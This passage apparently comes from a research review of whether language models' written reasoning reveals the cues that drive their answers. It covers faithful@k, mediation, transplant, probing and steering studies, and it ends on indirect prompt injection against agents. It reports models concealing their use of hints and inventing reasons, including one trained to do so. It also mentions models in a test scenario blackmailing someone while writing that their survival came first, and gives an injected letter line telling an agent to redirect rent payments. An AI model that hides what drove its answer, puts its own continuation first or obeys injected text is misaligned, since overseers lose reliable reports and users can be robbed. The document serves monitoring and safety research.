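Here n is the number of traces that ended in the cued answer, c is how many of them mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose ten traces ended in D for the man with the swollen toe and two of them mentioned the cue. With one draw, faithful@1 is 2/10, or 20%. With three draws, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no trace that mentions the cue, so faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. With five draws, it is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

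Under the professor cue, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Under the metadata and black-square cues, the small models' curves hardly rose. Qwen-3-32B improved with all three cues, and most with the professor cue.

The steady rise in faithful@k, and its different curves for different cues, are weak evidence against the objection that the metric picks out favourable runs. Zaman and Srivastava argue that these patterns fit incomplete reporting better than occasional luck, but the formula rises with k whenever at least one trace mentions the cue. A model that mentioned a cue at random in 10% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, the figure would be under 8%, and the curve would look flat. Differences in the underlying rate could therefore produce both the rise and the differences between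 cues.

Errors by the judge may also inflate the results. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge model, gpt-oss-20b, against 100 hand-labelled traces. Only 36% of the traces it marked as disclosing the cue did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. It also marked about 11% of the non-disclosing traces as disclosing the cue. If such errors occurred independently, there would be about an 84% chance that a model that never disclosed the cue would appear to do so at least once in 16 attempts. The flat curves show that errors were not this common for every cue, but they could be more common for the professor cue, which a model can easily repeat in its trace without relying on it. The researchers reran Filler Tokens and FUR on traces with no cue-related words and found similar trends, so the judge's errors matter less for those results.

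Even a perfectly measured faithful@k has limited practical value to someone reading a single trace. It may show that the model can mention the cue, but the reader's trace still doesn't mention it.

### Two routes from the cue to the answer

A cue can affect the answer directly, when the model draws on the prompt as it answers, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning that the model writes first. Causal mediation analysis estimates the two effects by mixing prompts and traces. Zaman and Srivastava define them as follows, where P is the probability of the cued answer:

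direct effect = P(cued prompt, clean trace) − P(clean prompt, clean trace)

indirect effect = P(clean prompt, cued trace) − P(clean prompt, clean trace)

A clean trace is one the model wrote without the cue. In the swollen toe example, suppose the model gives D a probability of 5% when both the prompt and the trace are clean (the numbers here are invented). If the cue is added to the prompt but the clean trace, which argues for gout, is kept, the probability rises to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. If the cue is instead left out and the clean trace is replaced with the silent trace the model wrote when the cue was present, the probability is 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. The indirect effect must come through the text, because the cue is no longer in the prompt.

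With the professor cue, the three small models showed an indirect effect reliably above zero on every question set, even though their traces did not mention the cue. The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata cue and smaller with the black-squares cue, which agrees with the Filler Tokens results for the larger models.

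Qwen-3-32B was an exception. Under the metadata cue, its indirect effect was negative on both question sets, meaning that moving its silent traces to a clean prompt made the cued answer less likely. The cue seems to have influenced the answer through another route while the written reasoning worked against it. A person reading only the reasoning would get the direction of the cue's influence wrong.

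These experiments move the whole trace, which often includes its conclusion. If the silent trace ends with "so pseudogout fits best", the model may copy that conclusion regardless of the reasoning before it. A positive indirect effect therefore shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the argument leading to the conclusion contributes to that influence.

### Reasoning as a scratchpad

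*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than as a model's account of its own thinking. A model doesn't need to write down a cue it can use immediately, but if the cue takes several steps to work out, the model needs the scratchpad, and some of that work should appear there.

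To test whether written reasoning reveals a clue's influence, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, and added a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles, such as a programmer's note on a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Among 21,272 responses with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

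This result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness. A trace meets this standard if it shows every major step, even if it misdescribes where the steps came from. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The trace meets the relaxed standard because it shows the whole calculation, even though the model made up the dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, even when the clues were complex.

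METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem, the trace and the response but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and correctly judged that 96.2% of the responses written without a clue had not used one. It still detected about 99% of cases when the clues needed no written reasoning, though the traces left out many of these clues.

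The medical monitor in the previous section did far worse, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. METR's models could not solve the problems themselves, so a correct answer without a working derivation would stand out. In the medical task, a model can write a plausible argument for pseudogout in an older patient even when a cue led it to that diagnosis. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the clues gave correct answers, so the models had no misleading input to recognise. A model can also follow a cue like "The correct answer is D" without a scratchpad. METR's argument is convincing for cues that take work to use, but less reassuring about cues that simply state an answer. This is consistent with the drop in silent influence that Dhoot and colleagues found when models had to decode the cue.

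### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the text

The simplest way to test whether a model uses its trace is to damage the trace and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several such tests, developed for the models of the time.

In the truncation test, the researcher cuts the trace off partway and asks for the answer. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives a version that uses probabilities:

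truncation score for step i = log P(answer | question, whole trace) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

Suppose the model gives D a probability of 0.90 after the whole toe trace and 0.30 after the first three sentences. The score for the fourth sentence is log(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10 with natural logarithms, so the rest of the text raised the probability of D. If the first three sentences already gave 0.88, the score would be about 0.02. That low score could mean that D was already highly probable before the model wrote anything, or that the first three sentences made it so.

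In the corruption test, a researcher inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corruption changed answers much more often when models had broken a question into smaller ones than when they had written an ordinary chain of thought. How much a model depends on its written reasoning can therefore vary with how it writes it.

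The paraphrasing test checks for information hidden in a trace's exact wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded progressively more of each trace and let the model continue. The share of answers that matched the original generally rose smoothly as they paraphrased more of the text. This gives little support to the idea of a coded message, which partial rewording should have disrupted. The result doesn't rule out that the cue influenced the trace's ordinary meaning, because a paraphrase preserves a biased choice of facts.

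More recent work measures the effect of individual steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete everything after it and record how far the model's margin for the correct answer falls. The margin is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the best alternative, adjusted for differences between models:

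NLDD = 100 × (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace|

If corrupting a model's reasoning cuts its margin for the right answer from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. On school arithmetic problems, two of the three models scored above 96. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of a set of logic problems correctly but scored −52.5, which means that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Correct reasoning followed by a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

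One drawback of damaging the text is that a model may ignore or repair a sentence it would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined this in scenarios where models could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They tried to deter the behaviour by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had effects close to zero. When the researchers instead sampled many continuations from the model and picked one that expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and for some types of sentence the behaviour disappeared. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses has no influence.

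### Does a particular step feed into the answer?

An edit may change a model's answer by confusing the model. To guard against this, flip-to-target tests check for a specific new answer predicted in advance. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses lookup problems with invented names, in which each fact leads to the next. A model might have to find X's neighbour, then the neighbour's teacher, and write down each name. If the neighbour were someone else, the facts in the prompt would lead to a different, known answer.

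The researchers ran a second version of each problem in which one step produced a different name, and saved the activations from that name's tokens. They then copied these activations into the original run at the same step, a technique called activation patching. The written trace still showed the original name, but at one layer the model now processed the other one. If the final answer changed as predicted, the researchers counted the step as feeding into it.

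In Qwen3-4B, patching a written step at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for a random position. Patching the original fact in the prompt gave 83%, so the written steps carried most of the effect that this method could detect. By layer 20, patching a step had no effect, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, and the rate fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on those with six.

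Editing the name in the text gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. Patching could also understate it. A patch alters one layer and can cut off part of a name when the two names differ in length, while an edited word affects every layer and stays visible to the model.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that text editing can err in the other direction. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in written steps, then changed a number in one step. If "511 + 30" became "611 + 30", a model that relied on the text should write 641. Across the steps they tested, the model gave the altered result only 39.3% of the time. When they let it continue freely, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 44 of 60 hand-labelled cases. In 14 others, it reached the right answer without openly correcting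 it, sometimes by adding an odd extra step that made the altered number fit.

The model may still use its written steps in normal use, even though it relied little on the altered number. For one of the addition steps, patching the altered number into the middle layers produced the altered result much more often than editing the text did, with the highest rates between layers 5 and 19. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects a mistake in its early layers and then draws less information from the affected tokens. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, on unedited problems and forced the model to use them on edited ones. The altered result then appeared 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% with the model's own attention. With patterns from other edited problems, it appeared 14.7% of the time, so imposing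 recorded patterns was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

This shift in attention is an internal response to a bad step, and it may be related to the corrections the model writes. However, the mistake is in the model's own working, and the shift could result from a conflict with a sum the model has already computed. Kang and colleagues do not show that the model represents the altered number as something another party planted to mislead it.

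### Transplanting a silent trace

Macar and colleagues used text that the model itself wrote under the influence of a cue, which avoided handwritten edits. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the small model from the medical study, general-knowledge questions with a cue in which a professor named a wrong option. They asked each question 100 times with the cue and 100 times without, and chose 40 questions on which the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the cued answer without mentioning the professor.

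For the man with the swollen toe, their procedure would go as follows:

1. Take a silent trace that ended in D, and cut it after its first sentence.
2. Place that sentence at the start of the model's reasoning on the same question, with the cue removed.
3. Let the model finish its reasoning and answer 100 times, and record how often it chooses D.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

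The cue isn't in the prompt, so if D becomes more common than it is on the clean question, the transplanted text must be responsible. The result is a curve showing how the probability of D changes as the model receives more of the silent trace.

In the experiment, the cued answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the rise. The uncued model also did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, a model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and the cue slightly biases each one. The toe trace might mention the patient's age early, describe the crystals vaguely and never return to them. All of these sentences could be true, and a monitor would have trouble finding one that reveals the cue.

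Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often marks a model's return to an earlier step, appeared 30% less often when the cue was present. This comparison of cued and uncued reasoning is useful separate evidence because it doesn't rely on the selected silent traces.

The curve for any trace that ends in D has to rise from the clean question's low rate of D to a high one, whether or not a cue influenced the trace. Even without a cue, the model sometimes picks D (pseudogout) by chance, and transplanting one of those traces would also produce a rising curve. To measure what the cue adds, a researcher would need to compare cued traces with uncued traces that reached the same wrong answer.

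Macar and colleagues contrast nudged reasoning with post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model starts with the answer and writes an argument to fit it. They favour a genuine but biased reasoning process, partly because the influence builds up gradually and partly because such cues fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. Neither point shows which process produced a particular silent trace. A model that chose D at the outset would still write its argument one sentence at a time, and each sentence could make the argument more persuasive to the uncued model. The curve measures how the text affects a new run, so it doesn't show when the original run settled on its answer. The high failure rate reflects cases where the cue did not work, and rationalisation could still be common among those where it did.

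### Silent traces in medicine

Linzmayer and Elhadad applied the method to medical questions to compare two kinds of cue, fabricated evidence and bare assertions. They selected 40 silent traces from the same small DeepSeek model, 20 for each kind. Every trace ended in the cued answer. Each came from a question on which the cue raised the rate of that answer by more than 20 percentage points, based on ten runs with the cue and ten without. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence, added the text before the cut to the question without the cue, and sampled 30 continuations from each cut.

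They summarised each curve by its halfway point, the earliest position in the trace at which the cued answer reached a probability of 50%. Positions run from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end.

| | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Median halfway point | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Median of the average probability of the cued answer along the trace | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The difference is large for such a small sample, and both comparisons were significant (p < 0.001). Traces in the two groups had similar median lengths, at 88 and 74 sentences.

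The kind of cue may explain this. A false claim about crystals gives the model something to reason from, and under the scoring rules, a trace counts as silent if it draws conclusions from the claim without restating it. Those conclusions could appear early in the trace and influence the answer to a clean question. "The correct answer is D" contains no medical content, so an argument for D may not become persuasive until the model starts choosing between the options.

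However, Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matched control with clean traces. The late rise for assertions may partly reflect when this model's answer normally becomes fixed. Ye and colleagues found that corrupting a step had its greatest effect about 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, on tasks with no misleading cues. Their models and tasks were different, but a halfway point of 0.72 is not unusual enough by itself to indicate an assertion's influence. Selection could also matter, since few traces fail to mention fabricated evidence, and those few may differ from the rest.

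In a second experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 40 silent traces that had resisted the cue. This time they left the cue in the prompt and measured how quickly the resisting text reduced the rate of the cued answer. The rate fell to 50% at a median position of 0.29 for evidence and 0.55 for assertions. This was the same order as before, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046).

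At the end points of these curves, with the entire resisting trace in place, the model still chose the cued answer about 28% of the time when the cue was an assertion, compared with 3% for evidence. The written reasoning carries some of the cue's influence but not all of it, since an assertion in the prompt can evidently still affect the answer after the model has written a whole argument for a different one.

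### Influence without recognition

Transplant experiments can show that a silent trace carries a cue's influence, but they would give the same result whether or not the model had recognised the cue as misleading. Two runs could produce the same silent argument for pseudogout even if the activations represented "The correct answer is D" as a planted falsehood in one run and as a helpful answer key in the other. Moving the text to a clean prompt leaves those activations behind, so the two traces would produce identical curves.

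Editing and resampling could tell us more about a trace that does state a doubt. Macar and colleagues developed a test of whether a stated reason affects what a model does. They resample from the sentence that gives the reason, repeating this whenever the idea returns, until they have traces without it. In their blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. These statements were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail.

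The same method could remove "The line naming D looks wrong" from the doubting toe trace and measure whether the model chooses D more often. If it does, the written doubt was making the model less likely to choose D. If the rate stays the same, the sentence had little effect on the answer, but it might still accurately describe an internal state that also had little effect.

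## Do activations show influence that the reasoning leaves out?

If a model answers D for the man with the swollen toe and never mentions the added sentence, a researcher with access to the activations could try to predict from them which option the sentence named, or whether the model would have answered D without it. The second prediction is much closer to what a reader of the trace wants to know.

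### Recovering the hinted option

Mirtaheri and Belkin attempted both predictions with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, on academic subjects (MMLU), algebra (AQuA), school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each cue was an expert's opinion, a metadata tag containing an answer, or an earlier reply, written in the model's name, that gave an answer. They made a separate prompt pointing to each option, so some of the cues were correct.

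To keep only silent traces, they dropped any that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not apply this filter to the earlier-reply hint, so some traces in that condition may refer to the reply.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could usually recover the hinted option at the end of Qwen's and Gemma's traces, but their accuracy varied more earlier in the trace. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, a probe at layer 20 was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% accurate at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer.

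The model could still have had access to the hint during the dip, because each of these probes uses the activations at a single token, and the model can draw on the prompt through attention at later tokens. Boppana and colleagues found a similar limit when predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answer during its reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens were 32% accurate, while probes that pooled information from all the tokens so far were 88% accurate. The rise at the end is less surprising because in many runs the model is about to give the hinted answer. The runs in which the model rejected the hint are more informative, and recovery was high in those too.

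All of this is evidence only that the model encodes "D", since a probe could recover "D" equally well whether the model trusted the sentence, ignored it or recognised it as a trick.

### Separating influence from agreement

The more useful test compares motivated runs, where the answer moved to the hinted option, with aligned runs, where the model chose that option even without the hint. Both kinds of run end in the hinted option, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting that the answer matches the hint.

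Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe called a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which can detect patterns that a linear probe misses. It scores a new activation vector x by its similarity to the N training examples:

score(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + α_N K(x_N, x)

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

The similarity K is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant L controls how quickly it falls, and the matrix M controls how much each direction in the activations counts towards the distance. Training alternates between two steps:

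1. With M fixed, find the weights α that make the scores match the labels, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Measure how the score changes when each training vector moves slightly, and rebuild M so that the directions with the most effect count for more.

The second step replaces M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples, where ∇f is the gradient of the score. The researchers repeated the two steps for ten rounds.

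For example, suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, L is 1, and only the first number distinguishes motivated from aligned runs. Two runs at (0, 0) and (0, 2) should then count as alike. If M gives both numbers a weight of 1, the distance between the runs is 2 and their similarity is exp(−2), or 0.14. If training cuts the weight on the second number to 0.01, the distance falls to 0.2 and the similarity rises to 0.82.

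At the end of the trace, these probes separated motivated from aligned runs better than a language model that read the text, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the text reader did with the whole trace. In a harder task, Mirtaheri and Belkin included resistant runs, in which the model kept its own different answer, and tried to predict before any reasoning which runs would be motivated. Average AUROCs on this task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across the models, question sets and hints.

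The paired runs provide the evidence of influence and the labels for the probe. The probe shows that the activations contain information about this influence even when the trace doesn't mention it. But activations that predict influence don't necessarily represent the fact that the model is being influenced. Before the reasoning starts, a high probe score on the swollen toe question could mean that the model has already moved to D, or only that its knowledge of gout is weak enough for a hint to sway it.

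The labels also don't depend on whether the hint is misleading. A run counts as motivated if a correct hint moves the model from its first answer, D, to the right answer, B, and also if a false hint moves it from B to D. A probe could therefore separate motivated from aligned runs perfectly even if the model never represented any hint as false.

### Harder questions and noisy labels

Some of the signal may come from the question instead of the hint. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with four options and run four times, with the hint pointing to a different option each time. On easy questions the model always keeps its own answer, giving one aligned run and three resistant runs per question. On hard questions it always follows the hint, giving one aligned run and three motivated runs. A probe that detected only difficulty would separate motivated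 from aligned runs with an AUROC of 0.75, and motivated runs from all the others with an AUROC of 0.90. Real questions don't divide this neatly, but a probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.82 without detecting anything about how the model processed the hint.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked for this problem in a similar experiment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B maths problems that the models had previously answered incorrectly, adding a remark from the user that suggested the correct answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to this answer without mentioning the remark, and compared them with traces from problems the models had solved unaided. Before recording activations, they removed the remark from the prompt so that the probe could not simply detect it. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of telling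 the two groups apart.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question alone | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trained classifier that reads the text | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the completed trace | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Difficulty seems to explain part of the result, but the activations at the end of the trace contain more information. A probe trained on these hinted traces also had some success on separate traces that human annotators had judged for faithfulness. For Llama, it distinguished faithful from unfaithful traces among wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62, averaged over layers. The question-only probe did not transfer at all, so difficulty is unlikely to be the shared factor. The same test failed for Qwen.

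The labels are noisy. When Angdembay and colleagues asked the models the switched problems once more without the remark, the models solved 59% of them. For many of these problems, the model did not need the remark to reach the correct answer and may have switched by chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided random sampling by having their models always choose the most likely next token. Their labels still come from one run per prompt, and they don't show whether a harmless rewording would have changed the answer.

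### Was the text monitor a fair opponent?

The text reader in Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison was GPT-5-nano, a small model. It received the hinted prompt, the full trace, the answer and a description of the hint, then rated from 0 to 1 how likely the tested model was to have answered differently without the hint. It therefore had enough information about the cue, but it did not have the tested model's answer to the unhinted question. Estimating that answer well would require knowledge of how the tested model handles such questions.

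The probes were trained for this task on thousands of labelled runs by the same model, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of access to activations from the benefit of training on the task. Angdembay and colleagues' trained text classifier partly separates the two. For Qwen, it came within 0.1 of the probe, although it represented the text with RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model. A large current model trained on the same labels might close more of the gap.

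Mirtaheri and Belkin's results support using activations alongside text, especially before the model has written anything to monitor. They don't establish that the information a text monitor misses is absent from the text, and Macar and colleagues' transplant experiments give some reason to think part of it is present, spread over many individually harmless sentences.

### Answers that appear in activations before the text

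A trace may also leave out how early its answer took shape. Boppana and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on ordinary questions with no misleading cues. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe pooled the activations of all the tokens so far, with learned weights for the more relevant ones.
- A forced answer came from cutting the reasoning off and making the model choose an option immediately.
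- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the model was leaning towards, or answered "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% probability before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, by which they mean that the model's written deliberation doesn't match its apparent internal state, not that the model is being deceptive.

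To measure this over many questions, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the trace. A value near zero in the table means the two methods improved at about the same rate, even if one was more accurate throughout.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
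| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. On these harder questions, R1's text and activations revealed the answer at almost the same rate. A probe trained on random labels performed near chance, which suggests that the real probe found information in the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

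A probe may predict an answer early, before the model has committed to it. Someone who knows the subject could often guess R1's answer to an easy question before reading any of its reasoning, but the researchers told the monitor not to solve the question. A large gap between probe and monitor therefore shows only that the answer was predictable before the text revealed it, and the model might still have changed its answer if given a good reason.

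Still, the extra text often seemed unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Do written doubts match internal changes?

Written doubts such as "Wait" or "let me reconsider" would be poor evidence of an internal change if models also wrote them when nothing internal had changed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label these moments, then compared traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout with all other traces. In R1's MMLU traces, the labelled moments made up 2.0% of steps in the high-confidence traces and 4.5% in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

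According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but these rates don't support a claim that strong. Written doubts were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, but they still appeared when its confidence never dropped below 90%. A single "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain.

The timing was less consistent still. The researchers looked for a change of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of a written doubt. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the written doubts tended to come before the shifts, as if the text were driving the internal change. Changing the window and threshold altered these patterns substantially.

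In one clear case, R1 favoured an answer based on Python 2, then wrote at step 38 that the question specified Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Cases like this show that a written realisation can coincide with a real internal shift. Testing the same thing for a doubt about a planted sentence would need a probe for whether the model represents the sentence as misleading, since a probe for the final answer might not change when the model detects the planted sentence.

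### Causal evidence

None of these probes shows that the model uses the information they detect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an early case in which researchers went beyond detecting information, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five.

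The researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to a given word. They used it to trace the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and a division by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the hint. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new one.

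This is much stronger evidence of influence than a probe score, because it identifies and tests a route from the hint to a false step in the reasoning. But it covers only a handful of prompts, and Anthropic notes that the method captured a fraction of the model's computation and took hours of human work even on short prompts. The graph also didn't show why the model used the hint, and nothing in it suggests that the model represented the user's answer as wrong.

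Changing a model's internal state can produce similar false reasoning even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning. They subtracted the average activation for eventual "no" answers from the average for eventual "yes" answers. The resulting direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

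They then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote its reasoning. This flipped correct answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, although random directions at high strength also flipped up to about half of the answers. In the changed traces, the model tended either to invent a fact to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, or to list true facts and draw a conclusion that did not follow from them.

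A silent trace about the swollen toe could similarly misdescribe the crystals, or describe them correctly and still arrive at pseudogout. But Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, so they didn't show that the early state alone determined the answer. Flip rates were also low for both kinds of direction in the one reasoning model they tested.

Another approach is to train a model to hide its use of hints, so researchers know in advance what it is doing. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to follow hints while writing other reasons for its answers. The model reached 98% accuracy with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hint in its reasoning. They analysed it with transcoders, tools that approximate a model's computation using a large set of features. These transcoders came from the original model, so the places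 where they failed to reproduce the trained model's activations pointed to computation that training had added.

The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features inactive in the original model became active on every prompt tested, and Singhal and Kumar suggest they may help hide the hint. However, the signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from training, and the method couldn't separate reading a hint from harmless changes in format. Because the two features were active on every prompt, they could easily belong to the new format.

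The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (r = 0.971), and Singhal and Kumar conclude that the concealment doesn't depend on what the hint contains. Their result gives no sign that the model recognised the false hints. But format changes make up most of the signal, so the correlation could be this high even if the model processed false hints somewhat differently.

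### Are influence and disclosure separate inside the model?

A model that follows a cue without mentioning it might have no internal record of the influence, or it might have one that doesn't affect what it writes. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, an exploratory study with a write-up labeled "extremely rushed", looked for separate signals of influence and disclosure in OLMo-3.1-32B, using Young's hints and labels. After the reasoning, one probe predicted whether a hint had changed the answer (AUROC up to 0.95) and another predicted whether the trace disclosed it (0.89). Before the reasoning, neither probe's direction predicted the other property, and afterwards the two directions overlapped only slightly. The study did not test whether question difficulty explained the influence signal. It also changed no activations, so it can't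 show that the model uses the two signals separately.

Steering offers a more direct test. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built a vector from the difference between traces that mentioned a cue and traces that didn't, and added it while the model was writing. With a professor's wrong answer as the cue, Gemma-3 12B changed as follows on MMLU:

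| Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that chose the cued option | 32% | 35% |
| Traces that mentioned the cue | 62% | 89% |
| Cued answers whose trace did not mention the cue | 31% | 5% |

Disclosure rose sharply while uptake barely changed, which suggests that something inside this model affects whether it mentions a cue but has little effect on whether it follows one. A vector trained without naming a particular cue worked about as well, so the effect doesn't seem specific to cues about professors. The effect was much smaller on other question sets, and Gemma-3 4B and Qwen3.5-9B showed little or no consistent improvement.

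Steering did not necessarily make the traces better accounts of what had influenced the answer. Based on the table, the share of all runs that mentioned the cue and chose the cued option rose from about 22% to 33%, while the share that mentioned it but chose another option rose from about 40% to 56%. More than half of the new mentions therefore came from runs that chose another option, where the cue may have had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that steering could make a model describe factors that played no part in its answer. Their judge also counted any mention of the professor, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering made Gemma more likely to write that the professor was wrong.

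## Do agents recognise injected instructions without saying so or acting on it?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and reading what they return. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the new rent in a landlord's letter, and someone else has added a line to the letter telling the agent to redirect the user's payments. The added line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that reaches the agent through a tool's output and not from its user. The attacker controls only some of the text that a tool returns, and can't change the user's request or the agent's settings. But the model receives everything as one stream of tokens, so it is not guaranteed to treat the letter as information rather than as instructions.

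The influence of an injected instruction is often easier to observe than influence in the multiple-choice tests, because an agent that follows the instruction does something the task did not call for, such as sending an email or moving money. It is still hard to tell whether the model recognised the instruction as an intrusion.

### Predicting exposure from activations

Dong and colleagues studied eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-2B) to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). They ran the models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They combined these four environments with four sets of agent instructions (two with safety reminders) and six injection styles, which gave 92 usable settings and about 61,000 runs for most of the models.

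The researchers labelled each model turn as exposed if the latest tool result before it contained injected text, and as unexposed otherwise. The label does not depend on what the model did next. Between 13% and 23% of turns were exposed, depending on the model. Many unexposed turns came from runs with a planned attack, because the injected text appears only if the agent opens the item that contains it.

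The probe read the residual stream at a single token near the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole input but hasn't started its reply, so the probe can't pick up a warning from the model's own reasoning.

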